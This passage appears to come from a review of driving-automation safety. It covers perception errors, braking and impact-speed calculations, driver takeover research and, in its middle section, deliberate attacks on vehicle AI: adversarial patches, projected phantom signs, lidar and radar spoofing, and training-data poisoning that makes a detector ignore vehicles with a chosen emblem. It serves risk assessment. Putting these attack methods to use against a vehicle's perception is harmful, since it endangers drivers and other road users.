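A planner can fail even when the object list is right. Recordings of human driving contain few examples of recovery, because careful drivers rarely need to recover. If a planner trained on them steers slightly too far left, it reaches a position that is rare in its training data, makes a larger error there, and drifts further, so its own errors cause a distribution shift. Stationary vehicles in a motorway lane are also rare in the recordings. A network trained on thousands of hours of steady travel at 108 km/h has mostly learned to keep driving steadily.

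The measured effect of such failures depends heavily on the test method. An open-loop test compares the path a model proposes for a recorded scene with the path the human driver took, but the car never follows the proposed path. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports such a test of its end-to-end planner on nuScenes. When blank images replaced the normal ones, the average distance from the human's path rose from 0.59 m to 2.76 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.09 to 1.83 percent.

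That is a twentyfold increase, but the planner still avoided collisions in more than 98 percent of cases without receiving any image. Much recorded driving probably involves just continuing as before on a clear road, so a low collision rate in an open-loop test is weak evidence of safety.

Closed-loop tests, in which the model drives in a simulator and its errors affect what happens next, can rank models differently from open-loop tests. In the closed-loop comparison of *Bridging Past and Future*, the paper's own planner had an open-loop error of 0.71 m and a driving score of 50.1. An older model, which had extra guidance from an expert system in training, had a larger error of 1.70 m but a higher score of 59.9. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found a similar mismatch under sensor corruption. Two established end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, kept their paths close to the reference but did poorly on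 collision measures, which is possible because a path that stays within half a metre of the human's on average can still hit a parked car.

In *PriorEye* (2026), simulated severe mud on the camera reduced an end-to-end planner's score on a benchmark of difficult scenes by 53.2 percent. The score fell by 32.5 percent for a version that also retrieved stored visual information about the location. The stored information is unaffected by mud, but it does not include recent changes, such as a vehicle that stopped there a minute ago.

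*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed closed-loop results. Tao and colleagues ran end-to-end models with camera and lidar on 36 simulated routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km, and corrupted every frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The models combine the sensor data either with fixed equal weights, with learned attention (TransFuser), or with the team's own method, which estimates the reliability of each image and lidar region and suppresses the unreliable ones.

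| Combination method | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Reliability estimates | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The scores varied between runs by about 5 to 7 points (one standard deviation), so only the larger differences are meaningful. A model with only the corrupted camera scored 18.4, while the equal-weights model scored 14.7 with the same corrupted camera and a clean lidar. The gap is within this variation, but there is no sign that the clean lidar helped. Redundant hardware is of little use if the software cannot recognise which data are bad. The comparison includes no runs with clean sensors, so it ranks the methods but does not show how much the corruption lowered the scores.

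How a system fails is as informative as its scores. In simulated darkness, TransFuser's image processing classed the gravel beside the road as drivable, and the car left the road at a bend. According to Tao and colleagues, disturbances that affect the whole frame, such as low light and motion blur, tended to make TransFuser leave the road, while local ones, such as dirt on part of the lens, tended to cause collisions. They base this on watching the runs and do not report how often each outcome occurred. The finding is still a useful lead for an assessor because it links a type of disturbance to a type of vehicle behaviour.

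Their reliability estimate rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level for 12 of the 13 fault types used in training, but only to 1.1 times for the other, a shift in colour. The colour shift was mild, and it is unknown whether it would have harmed the driving. Still, a runtime monitor that relied on this estimate might not detect such a fault, and real faults may not resemble any of the 13.

### Flashing lights and flickering confidence

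Flashing emergency lights can make an object detector fail rhythmically. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) investigated this effect after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers filmed a car with red and blue flashing lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame.

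The detectors recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. When the lights were on, the confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One of them had a confidence of 0.98 in a frame without flashing and 0.03 in a frame with it. The effect also appeared, to differing degrees, in footage from seven commercial driver assistance cameras and a smartphone.

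To find the cause, Feldman and colleagues then measured the flashing with a light sensor and found a peak at about 1.3 flashes per second. The detectors' confidence scores peaked at the same frequency, which closely links their fluctuation to the lights. The flare changes the car's colours and brightness in the image, and the confidence changes with them. The pattern of light also affected detection. Under one set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90 percent of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but under a red and blue set, 20 percent of its scores fell below 0.4.

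In a series of recordings from 5 m away, the lowest confidence of Faster R-CNN fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness. Three trackers added after the detector did not fill the gaps in detection. Feldman and colleagues then combined a network that removes flare with a detector retrained on images of flashing lights. This raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest values by 0.33 on two detectors.

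The experiment doesn't explain the Tesla crashes, and Feldman and colleagues note that the technical causes of those crashes may differ from their findings. They had access to a Tesla camera but not to Tesla's detector, and the detectors they used had been trained on general photographs, not on a manufacturer's driving data. Still, the effect seems to occur outside the laboratory. When they reported it to the US road safety agency NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights under certain circumstances.

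At 1.3 flashes per second, one cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, and a car at 30 m/s travels 23 m in that time. If the confidence dips for only a quarter of each cycle, a camera recording 30 frames per second still loses the vehicle for about six frames in a row.

### Why the sequence of errors matters

If a detector misses a vehicle in 10 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If each miss instead makes a miss in the next frame 90 percent likely, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, which is more than 6,000 times as high for the same overall miss rate. A benchmark that counts missed objects frame by frame would give both cases the same score.

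Misses tend to cluster because their causes, such as fog or dirt on the lens, persist from frame to frame. In the example with dependent misses, at 30 frames a second, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average, or a third of a second. About one run in 21 lasts at least a second, and a run that long begins roughly every 70 seconds. With independent misses, it would practically never occur.

Whether a gap in detection is dangerous depends on the approach. An assessor can work backwards from the collision, determining how much lost braking would cause it and then which sequences of missed detections would cause that loss. In a thinner fog, for example, the detector could first recognise the stopped vehicle at 100 m. From 30 m/s with braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 m to stop, which leaves 25 m to spare. The car travels one metre per frame, so the detector can miss 25 frames before the car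 must start to brake. If the tracker waits for five further frames and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, these delays use up 11 m, and the detector can miss only 14 frames.

A requirement on the detector can now be tied to the crash by allowing no more than 14 missed frames between 100 m and the start of braking. Requiring a miss rate below 10 percent does not do this, because a detector can meet that limit and still miss the vehicle for a whole second at the worst moment.

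Many trackers keep a confirmed vehicle for several frames without a new detection, which bridges short gaps. If a gap outlasts this period, the car stops braking. In half a second without braking, it travels about 15 m at 30 m/s but only 5 m at 10 m/s. It travels farther if cruise control treats the lane as free and accelerates back to its set speed. One long gap can also do more harm than several short ones of the same total length, since the car can brake harder between short gaps to compensate.

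This backward analysis works for trackers and planners that follow rules engineers can read. For an end-to-end network with no object list, the assessor has to disturb the input and observe the resulting path or speed, which takes many more trials.

### From model errors to vehicle behaviour

The driver experiences these errors only through the car's behaviour, such as failing to slow down or braking for no reason. Several errors can lead to the same behaviour, so a risk assessment needs a list of errors, a list of behaviours, and the links between them.

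| What the car does | Errors that can cause it | Example on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | Missed object, class that the planner ignores, vehicle placed in the next lane | The stopped vehicle never scores above the threshold |
| Brakes late | Late detection, overestimated distance, lost track | The first report comes at 60 m |
| Brakes needlessly | False object, vehicle from the next lane placed in the car's own | The software takes a bridge for a stopped truck |
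| Leaves its lane | Misread marking, drivable area too wide, wrong path from an end-to-end model | Lane centring follows a wet seam in the asphalt |
| Drives at the wrong speed | Misread sign, wrong speed of the vehicle ahead, wrong road on the map | Cruise control adopts the limit for the exit lane |

The danger of needless braking depends on the traffic behind. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, it slows by 6 m/s. A following driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² ends up about 10 m closer, which causes a collision if the gap was 8 m but not if it was 30 m. Making the detector more sensitive to faint shapes in fog therefore lowers the risk of hitting something ahead but raises the risk of being hit from behind.

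A small steering error can quickly cause a lane departure. At 30 m/s, a heading error of one degree carries the car sideways by about half a metre per second. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centred car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m on each side, so it reaches the marking after about 1.5 seconds. If the system misses a stationary vehicle, the driver feels no change in the car's movement, because the car continues as it did while the system was working.

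### The braking calculation for the fog case

From a speed v of 30 m/s, with a deceleration a of 6 m/s² (firm braking for a wet road), the car needs v²/2a = 900/12 = 75 m to stop. If the detector first recognises the stopped vehicle at 60 m, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once. Its speed at impact after braking over the distance d is

v_impact = √(v² − 2ad) = √(900 − 720) = √180 ≈ 13.4 m/s

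or about 48 km/h. Every delay between detection and braking uses up distance at full speed.

| Where full braking begins | Possible reason | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | Detection in time | 0 km/h |
| 60 m | Braking at once on detection at 60 m | 48 km/h |
| 55 m | Tracker waits for five further frames | 56 km/h |
| 49 m | Brakes also need 0.2 s to respond | 64 km/h |
| 30 m | One second of delay in total | 84 km/h |
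| Never | Missed object | 108 km/h |

The impact speed is high for a shortfall of only 15 m because braking removes the same amount of kinetic energy with every metre, so speed falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. After 60 m, the car has lost 80 percent of its kinetic energy but only 55 percent of its speed. Recognising the vehicle just 10 m earlier, at 70 m instead of 60 m, would therefore cut the impact speed from 48 to 28 km/h.

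The figures assume that the system uses the full 6 m/s² as soon as it brakes. Cruise control often brakes more gently for comfort and leaves harder braking to the emergency function. If it braked at only 3.5 m/s² and nothing else intervened, the car would need 129 m to stop. With detection at 60 m, it would hit the vehicle at about 79 km/h.

A lower speed helps more reliably than a better detector. To stop within 60 m at a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car can travel at no more than 97 km/h if it brakes immediately, or 77 km/h if it starts braking after one second. If the system kept its set speed of 108 km/h in this fog, the car would be going too fast to stop within its camera's range even before the stopped vehicle came into view.

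## Deliberate interference with sensors and models

An attacker arranges the conditions deliberately, for example to hide a particular vehicle from a particular camera, whereas fog occurs by chance. An attack therefore changes every factor in the probability calculation for the disturbance (D), the wrong output (W) and the missing correction (N).

For weather, P(W | D) is an average over the conditions that happen to occur on the road. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 random patterns on the back of a truck makes a detector miss the truck. Few drivers will ever follow such a truck by chance. An attacker who can test patterns on a similar detector can search until one works and then use only that one, which raises P(W | D) from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1. The attacker can also raise P(N | D, W) by choosing an unlit bend at night, where the driver is least likely to step in.

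Past driving gives no usable estimate of P(D). Weather records can be used to estimate the frequency of fog because next winter will roughly resemble the last ten, but the frequency of attacks depends on motives, the price of equipment and newly published attack methods. A manufacturer whose cars have covered a billion kilometres without an attack has therefore learned little about the coming year. Because a whole fleet often runs the same software, a pattern that works on one car may also work on all the others.

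### Ways of interfering

The simplest attacks alter what the camera has to read, such as signs and lane markings. Researchers often use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that they compute using a neural network to push the network's scores towards a wrong answer. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, study patterns that recognition models classify as real signs while people notice nothing unusual.

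An attacker can also trick a driver assistance system into an unwanted reaction with a two-dimensional image of an object, which *bAdvertisement* (2022) calls a phantom. The attacker can project the phantom onto the road or show it on a digital billboard. The method in *bAdvertisement* hides a road sign inside a printed advertisement, so the attacker can be far away when a car reacts to it.

An attacker can interfere with a sensor directly using light or radio signals. A strong light saturates camera pixels as low sun does. A lidar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return, so a pulse from another source can create a point where there is no object. An attacker's transmitter can mask a radar's faint echoes, as the radar of an oncoming car sometimes does by accident.

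Data poisoning compromises a network during training, long before the car is on the road. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) describe an attacker who uploads manipulated images to a training dataset, causing the network to err only in specific contexts. Ordinary testing will probably miss this. For example, if the images teach a detector to ignore vehicles with a certain emblem, and no test image contains that emblem, the detector can score as well as one trained on unmanipulated data.

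Many laboratory attacks change pixel values after the camera has captured the image, often by amounts no person could see. On the road, an attacker would need access to the data inside the car to do this. For this reason, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) separates these digital attacks from projected images. A projected lane line is visible on the road itself, and a model that follows it is doing what its developers trained it to do.

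### Projected images on production cars

The best-known experiments on commercial products used only pictures. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers projected false traffic signs in front of a unit from Mobileye, a maker of camera-based driver assistance, and the unit registered them as real. The paper describes this as "effectively remote controlling" the car. That is a strong phrase, since an attacker using false signs can control the car only to the extent that it acts on its sign recognition.

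A year later, in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driving computer (HW 2.5 and HW 3). The early version of the paper, which covers only the older of the two Tesla computers, reports that phantoms made the systems brake, steer into the oncoming lane and display notices about nonexistent signs. In another experiment, a digital billboard briefly showed a stop sign inside an advertisement, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

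Accounts differ on how brief the image can be. The website of Nassi and colleagues gives 0.125 seconds for the billboard experiment. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises a Wired article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye unit.

At 30 frames a second, an image that lasts 0.125 seconds appears in about four frames, and one that lasts 0.42 seconds appears in about thirteen. A tracker that waits for five further frames would reject the shorter image but accept the longer one. To defend against both, it would have to wait for thirteen further frames, and our car in the fog travels 13 m in that time. The car would start braking 47 m from the stopped vehicle instead of 55 m and hit it at 66 km/h instead of 56, even if the brakes responded instantly.

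Nassi and colleagues propose a different check, a model that analyses a detected object's context, surface and reflected light to judge whether the object is real. Its AUC was 0.99, meaning it would rank a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real object 99 times out of 100. But real objects vastly outnumber phantoms. If the car met one phantom for every million real objects, and the check wrongly rejected one real object in 1,000, it would reject 1,000 real objects, possibly including stopped vehicles, for each phantom the car met.

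Nobody had encountered such attacks in the wild by early 2020, according to the abstract quoted by Security Affairs. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to the risk of exposure, because earlier methods required the attacker to approach the scene. Using a drone with a projector or a hacked billboard removes much of that risk, and a projected image leaves no sticker behind as evidence. Both the observation and the experiments are now six years old. The experiments show that commercial systems of that generation treated phantoms as real, but current cars would have to be tested separately.

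Newer work on projection includes tests on research vehicles. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track five seconds into the run and kept them there for eight seconds. The paper describes such features as looking authentic to both the camera and human observers. Unlike a stop sign in an advertisement, a convincing lane line does not look out of place to a person.

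### Why sign attacks often failed on commercial cars

Attacks that fooled research models about half the time rarely worked on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested published attacks on four unnamed production car models. Only two of 30 attack combinations had any effect, a success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

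A possible major reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if later frames no longer show it clearly. A sticker that hides the sign from a research model in most frames can score well in a frame-by-frame evaluation and still fail on the car, because a few clear frames are enough for the car to recognise the sign. Memory should also help an attacker who wants to add a false sign, since the car may continue to register the sign after its image has vanished.

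An attack can fool the recognition system without changing how the car drives. According to *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023), changing a detected object's class or probability does not necessarily cause unsafe behaviour in adaptive cruise control. Attackers also rarely have the manufacturer's model to test on, and a pattern tuned to one network may not work on another.

The low success rate deserves some caution. The researchers made three runs per combination, and an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. They also drove at 5 mph (2.2 m/s) in a car park. At that speed, a car takes 27 seconds to cover the last 60 m before a sign, and a camera with 30 frames a second records about 800 frames, compared with 60 at 30 m/s.

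Take a sticker that hides the sign in 99 percent of frames, and assume that the frames are independent. The probability that the car recognises the sign at least once is

1 − 0.99^800 ≈ 0.9997 at 5 mph

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45 at 108 km/h

In practice, missed detections cluster, so both figures are too high, but a low-speed test still clearly favours a car that remembers signs. The same sticker could be much more effective at motorway speed.

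### Rating a threat by impact and feasibility

Because there is no frequency to use for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, rates how hard an attack would be. In its procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the analyst lists the assets, meaning anything whose compromise could cause damage, and the property of each that needs protection, such as the integrity of the perception output. The analyst then writes threat scenarios, each describing an attacker, a means of attack, a weakness and an outcome.

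The analyst rates each scenario for impact and feasibility. Impact covers safety, financial, operational and privacy damage, each rated from negligible to severe. Feasibility ranges from very low to high, and one accepted method derives it from the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. The analyst combines the two ratings into a risk value, then decides whether to reduce, accept, share or avoid the risk.

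Pavlitska and colleagues combine TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262 to compare the safety and security risks of the same weakness. They use a simpler scale of low, medium and high. One row of their security table fits the case of the stopped vehicle well. In it, somebody puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the network detects an empty road. The impact is high because a crash could follow, and the feasibility is medium because the attacker has to get physically close. Together these give a high risk, which the developer should reduce by making the model more robust to physical changes and by adversarial training, in which the training data include manipulated images.

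The medium rating is based only on access, but the sticker also has to work. Given the sign study, an assessor could argue for a lower feasibility rating for a particular production car. That argument would hold only until someone developed a pattern for the car's actual AI model or a software update changed the model. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and that they used neither incident data nor an expert panel.

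The matching row of the safety table lists the weakness as a lack of robustness against crafted inputs. It rates controllability as C3 (difficult or impossible to control) because Level 4 and above have no fallback to the driver. The analysis as a whole assumes Level 3 or higher. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that controllability generally rises to C3 from Level 3 upwards because the person on board may be unable to control the vehicle, for example due to a disability or a lack of driver training.

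The C3 rating therefore reflects the level of automation much more than the sticker. The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to be watching, so an assessor has to rate controllability again. On a clear day, that driver recognises a stopped vehicle despite the sticker on it, but in fog the driver may recognise it no earlier than the camera would have without the sticker.

The two tables are still worth comparing because their priorities differ. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, a fairly minor safety problem. These outputs matter more as a security problem, since an attacker can provoke them deliberately.

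### Whether the driver is a defence

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), researchers attacked the driver assistance system OpenPilot and added different safety mechanisms in turn. Simulated drivers prevented between 40 and 69.17 percent of accidents by intervening. Their average reaction time of 2.5 seconds was a critical delay. Our car covers 75 m in that time, which equals its entire stopping distance on the wet road. The percentages depend on how the researchers programmed the drivers' reaction.

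Emergency braking with its own data source did best in the same experiments. The separate source is essential because one patch may defeat both the cruise control and an emergency brake that uses the same camera software.

How much a real driver can do depends partly on what the driver can see. The entries below are inferred from how each type of interference works and are not measured detection rates.

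| Interference | What an attentive driver may notice | What the driver is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker that hides a sign from the camera | The sign, which a person can still read | A pattern that resembles dirt or graffiti |
| Projected object | A flat image that looks wrong on the road | A flash of less than half a second on a billboard |
| Projected lane lines | The car drifting from its expected path | The deception itself, if the lines look real |
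| Visible light aimed at the camera | The glare | That the glare is deliberate |
| Signals aimed at lidar or radar | Nothing outside the car | The signal |
| Poisoned training data | Only the car's odd behaviour | The trigger, which may be an everyday object |

Attackers can place a false image where the driver is unlikely to notice it. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, researchers studying these "phantom" images searched a video for the areas where a driver would be least likely to notice the inserted image.

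However, the driver does not always need to notice the attack. On a clear day, a driver can brake for the stopped vehicle whether slush or a jammer has disabled the radar. But with a phantom, there is no real obstacle to see, so the first thing the driver notices may be the braking. With another car close behind, the driver would have to press the accelerator in less than a second, while still wondering why the car braked.

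## Whether the driver notices and takes over in time

When a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver feels that something is wrong. In the fog case, the car continues at 108 km/h and gives no such cue. To prevent the crash, the driver has to look at the road, notice that the car isn't reacting to the stopped vehicle, decide what to do, move a foot to the brake, and brake hard enough in the remaining distance.

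These five steps determine the last factor in the risk formula, the probability that no timely correction follows a wrong output. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have succeeded, then

P(N | D, W) = 1 − p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅

If each step had a 0.95 probability of success, an invented value, the probability that all of them succeed would be 0.77, and the driver would fail in 23 percent of cases. An experiment that measured only one step would show a success rate of 95 percent.

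The steps also take time. The driver's time budget runs from the moment the obstacle becomes visible to the last moment at which full braking still prevents a collision. For a stationary obstacle that becomes visible at distance d,

time budget = (d − v²/2a) / v

The car in the fog case needs 75 m to stop, so a vehicle visible from 300 m away leaves the driver 7.5 seconds to look, notice, decide and move a foot to the brake. A vehicle that appears at 120 m leaves 1.5 seconds. At 60 m the time left is −0.5 seconds, so braking can no longer prevent the collision.

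### Watching a system that rarely fails

People are poor at watching for rare events. Their vigilance, or ability to stay attentive when almost nothing happens, declines after a while even when they are trying. Complacency is a separate problem, in which drivers check less often because they have never found anything wrong. A more reliable system makes both worse. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) calls this the irony of automation, in which drivers pay less attention and become less able to resume control as the system improves.

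A system that makes fewer errors can be safer overall even if its driver is less alert. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 100 km, and its alert driver misses one error in 1,000. Another makes such an error every 50,000 km, and its complacent driver misses one in four. The second system causes half as many uncorrected errors per kilometre. An assessor therefore needs both the error rate and the share of errors the driver misses, and must not combine the better system's error rate with the alertness of the worse system's driver.

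Eye-tracking studies support the concern about attention. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a paper on warnings in Level 2 cars, summarises earlier findings that drivers' gaze was more scattered in hands-off driving, and that they looked less at the centre of the road and less often at areas that matter for safety. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* offers a partial explanation. In manual driving, the eyes continually guide the hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, but drove less steadily and came closer to a collision after taking over.

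Distraction on real roads is harder to interpret. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that Jennifer Homendy, head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said drivers with automated systems engaged are much more likely than others to focus on their phones or infotainment screens. The system may cause the distraction, but drivers may also switch it on because they want to use their phones. The driver is looking away in either case, so the cause hardly affects the risk in a given hour of assisted driving, but it matters a great deal when judging whether removing the system would help.

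### Looking at the obstacle without braking

Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated system for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibility.

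Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 39 percent) crashed while looking at the object. These drivers had completed the first step but had not understood that they needed to act. Victor and colleagues attribute this to an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers expected the car to deal with the object.

The figure includes the garbage bag, which a driver might reasonably decide to hit, so it is not a crash rate for stopped cars. It also does not measure how often such situations arise. But it makes the one-in-five driver failure rate assumed in the first example of the risk formula look less extreme.

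Drivers who do take over can still brake late because of what they expect the car to do. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows on the driver's retina, slowly at first and then faster. This growth, called looming, prompts drivers to brake. Some looming is normal with cruise control on, because the car often closes in on a slower vehicle before braking. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work on cruise control failures in which drivers braked later than in manual driving. Two models reproduced the delay. In one, drivers accumulate evidence of danger more slowly, and in the other, they ignore the looming they expect.

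Drivers can anticipate a system's failures only if someone has explained its weak points. According to WDBO, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham told the hearing that some systems struggle to detect stationary vehicles and that carmakers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual. Few drivers seem to read it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 90 percent of regular users had never read about their system's functions and limits. Better manuals may help less than one might hope, since explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes in the experiment by Victor and colleagues.

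### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, no warning signals that something is wrong or when to act, so the driver has to work out both, usually by noticing that the car has not reacted as expected.

Mole and colleagues measured how quickly people take over when automated steering fails. Twenty participants aged 20 to 32 supervised a simulated car on a bend at 8 m/s (29 km/h). During each 15-second trial, the car began to drift off course, sometimes severely and sometimes almost imperceptibly. The participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half of the trials, they also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of spoken letters, a task that demanded attention without requiring them to look away from the road.

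The researchers expressed the severity of each failure as F, the time in seconds until the car would leave its lane if nobody intervened. Without the listening task, the average time still remaining at takeover was about

remaining time = 0.33 + 0.36 · F

The average reaction time is 0.64 · F − 0.33 seconds, where F is the time in seconds that the failure allows. Drivers therefore react after an average of 0.95 seconds when a failure allows 2 seconds, and after 2.2 seconds when it allows 4. For every extra second available, they reacted almost two thirds of a second later. An assessor who measures reactions to a severe failure cannot assume that drivers would react as quickly to a slow drift.

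Drivers left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 percent. Mole and colleagues then used their statistical model to predict how often other drivers would take over too late. For failures in which the car would leave its lane after 2 seconds, they predicted 1.3 percent, or 4.4 percent with the listening task. They consider these figures a lower bound. Each participant went through 192 trials, so no failure came as much of a surprise, and there was no traffic. But the simulator did not move, so participants lacked a cue they would have in a real car.

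In earlier studies of announced takeovers, drivers who had not experienced one before reacted about a second later than those who had. Adding that second to the model raised the predicted failure rate to more than 75 percent on typical motorway and rural bends. About 61 percent of the variation in the measured responses came from differences between trials by the same person, so selecting or training quick drivers would remove only part of the risk.

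Paula and colleagues tested a failure they had previously observed in real cars. In their simulator, a shortened VW Golf on a moving platform, the simulated car left its lane in a tight bend because the rules limit how hard such a system may corner. Of 32 drivers, 31 had the system switched on in the bend, and all 31 crossed into the oncoming lane. They had driven less than 9 km without an error, yet 29 of them had their hands off the wheel. Trust is a plausible explanation, but the system also allowed 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and nobody can be hurt in a simulator.

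The researchers used video recordings to time the correction from the moment the front tyre crossed the centre line. On average, drivers took 0.37 seconds to begin moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, and another 0.65 seconds to reach the largest steering angle, for a total of 1.46 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car would travel 13 m in the 0.44 seconds of hand movement alone. The paper gives a range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds for the total, but this is the uncertainty in the average, so individual drivers can be considerably slower.

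Drivers with and without experience of assistance systems showed no significant difference, but the experiment had only 31 participants and could have missed a modest one. The system displayed a warning to take over 0.35 seconds after the car had crossed the line, which was too late to be much use to the driver. In the real cars, the warning had come another 0.65 seconds later.

Paula and colleagues also made the car brake hard for no reason. Drivers had to press the accelerator to override the system, which is the opposite of what people normally do in an emergency, and 25 of the 32 did not do so. Half the participants had read instructions based on real owner's manuals. Drivers had more trouble choosing the right response than noticing the error.

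The evidence is mixed on how quickly drivers react when the system fails to brake and gives no warning. One experiment cited by Paula and colleagues found that drivers using cruise control and lane centring braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers when the system ignored a braking vehicle ahead. Another found that experienced drivers who knew the system's limits could brake about as quickly as in manual driving. Experience may therefore shorten the delay for drivers who know which failure to expect.

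### Why published takeover times mislead

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that research has concentrated on takeovers in which the car issues a request, although silent failures are probably more common at Level 2. In their simulator experiment, 48 drivers each experienced six silent failures, by day or at night. The hazard was in plain view in half of the scenes and initially hidden in the other half, for example a pedestrian behind a parked car. A display of what the system had detected improved the drivers' awareness of the situation most.

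*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review describes the takeover as a transition from conditionally automated (Level 3) to manual driving, so the time is measured from the car's takeover request.

At Level 2, no takeover request marks the start of a silent failure. The Level 3 takeover time of 2.72 seconds could be too short for such a failure because it leaves out the time the driver needs to notice the error. It could also be too long, because many Level 3 participants were reading or watching a film and had plenty of time to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road. Takeover times from Level 3 are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for Level 2.

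*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers reacted sooner on average when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also reacted sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request or none. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, associates alerts with takeover times that were 64.7 percent shorter. At that ratio, a takeover that takes 2.7 seconds with an alert would take 7.7 seconds without one. This conversion is too crude for an assessment because the studies differ in much more than the alert, but it shows how much the measured speed may depend on the warning.

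Average takeover times also don't show how slow the drivers who crash may be. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual times could be much longer than the averages in the 129 studies, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that their analysis covered takeover time but not the quality of the takeover. A driver who grabs the wheel after 0.8 seconds and swerves into the next lane would therefore be recorded only as fast.

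### Errors that drivers correct

Researchers choose difficult moments for laboratory experiments, and crash records contain only the cases in which the correction failed, so neither shows how often drivers correct a problem successfully. Recordings of ordinary driving provide some of this information.

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The cars had equipment based on OpenPilot, which people can install themselves. In about two thirds of the recordings, the car's factory system was driving and OpenPilot only recorded. Wang and Zhou checked the videos and set aside takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206.

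In a separate analysis, Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323 (30 percent), the vehicle was visible in the video but was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. Wang and Zhou had no access to the factory system's internal data, so they do not claim that it missed the vehicle. Still, these cases look very much like perception errors, and the driver took over in each one.

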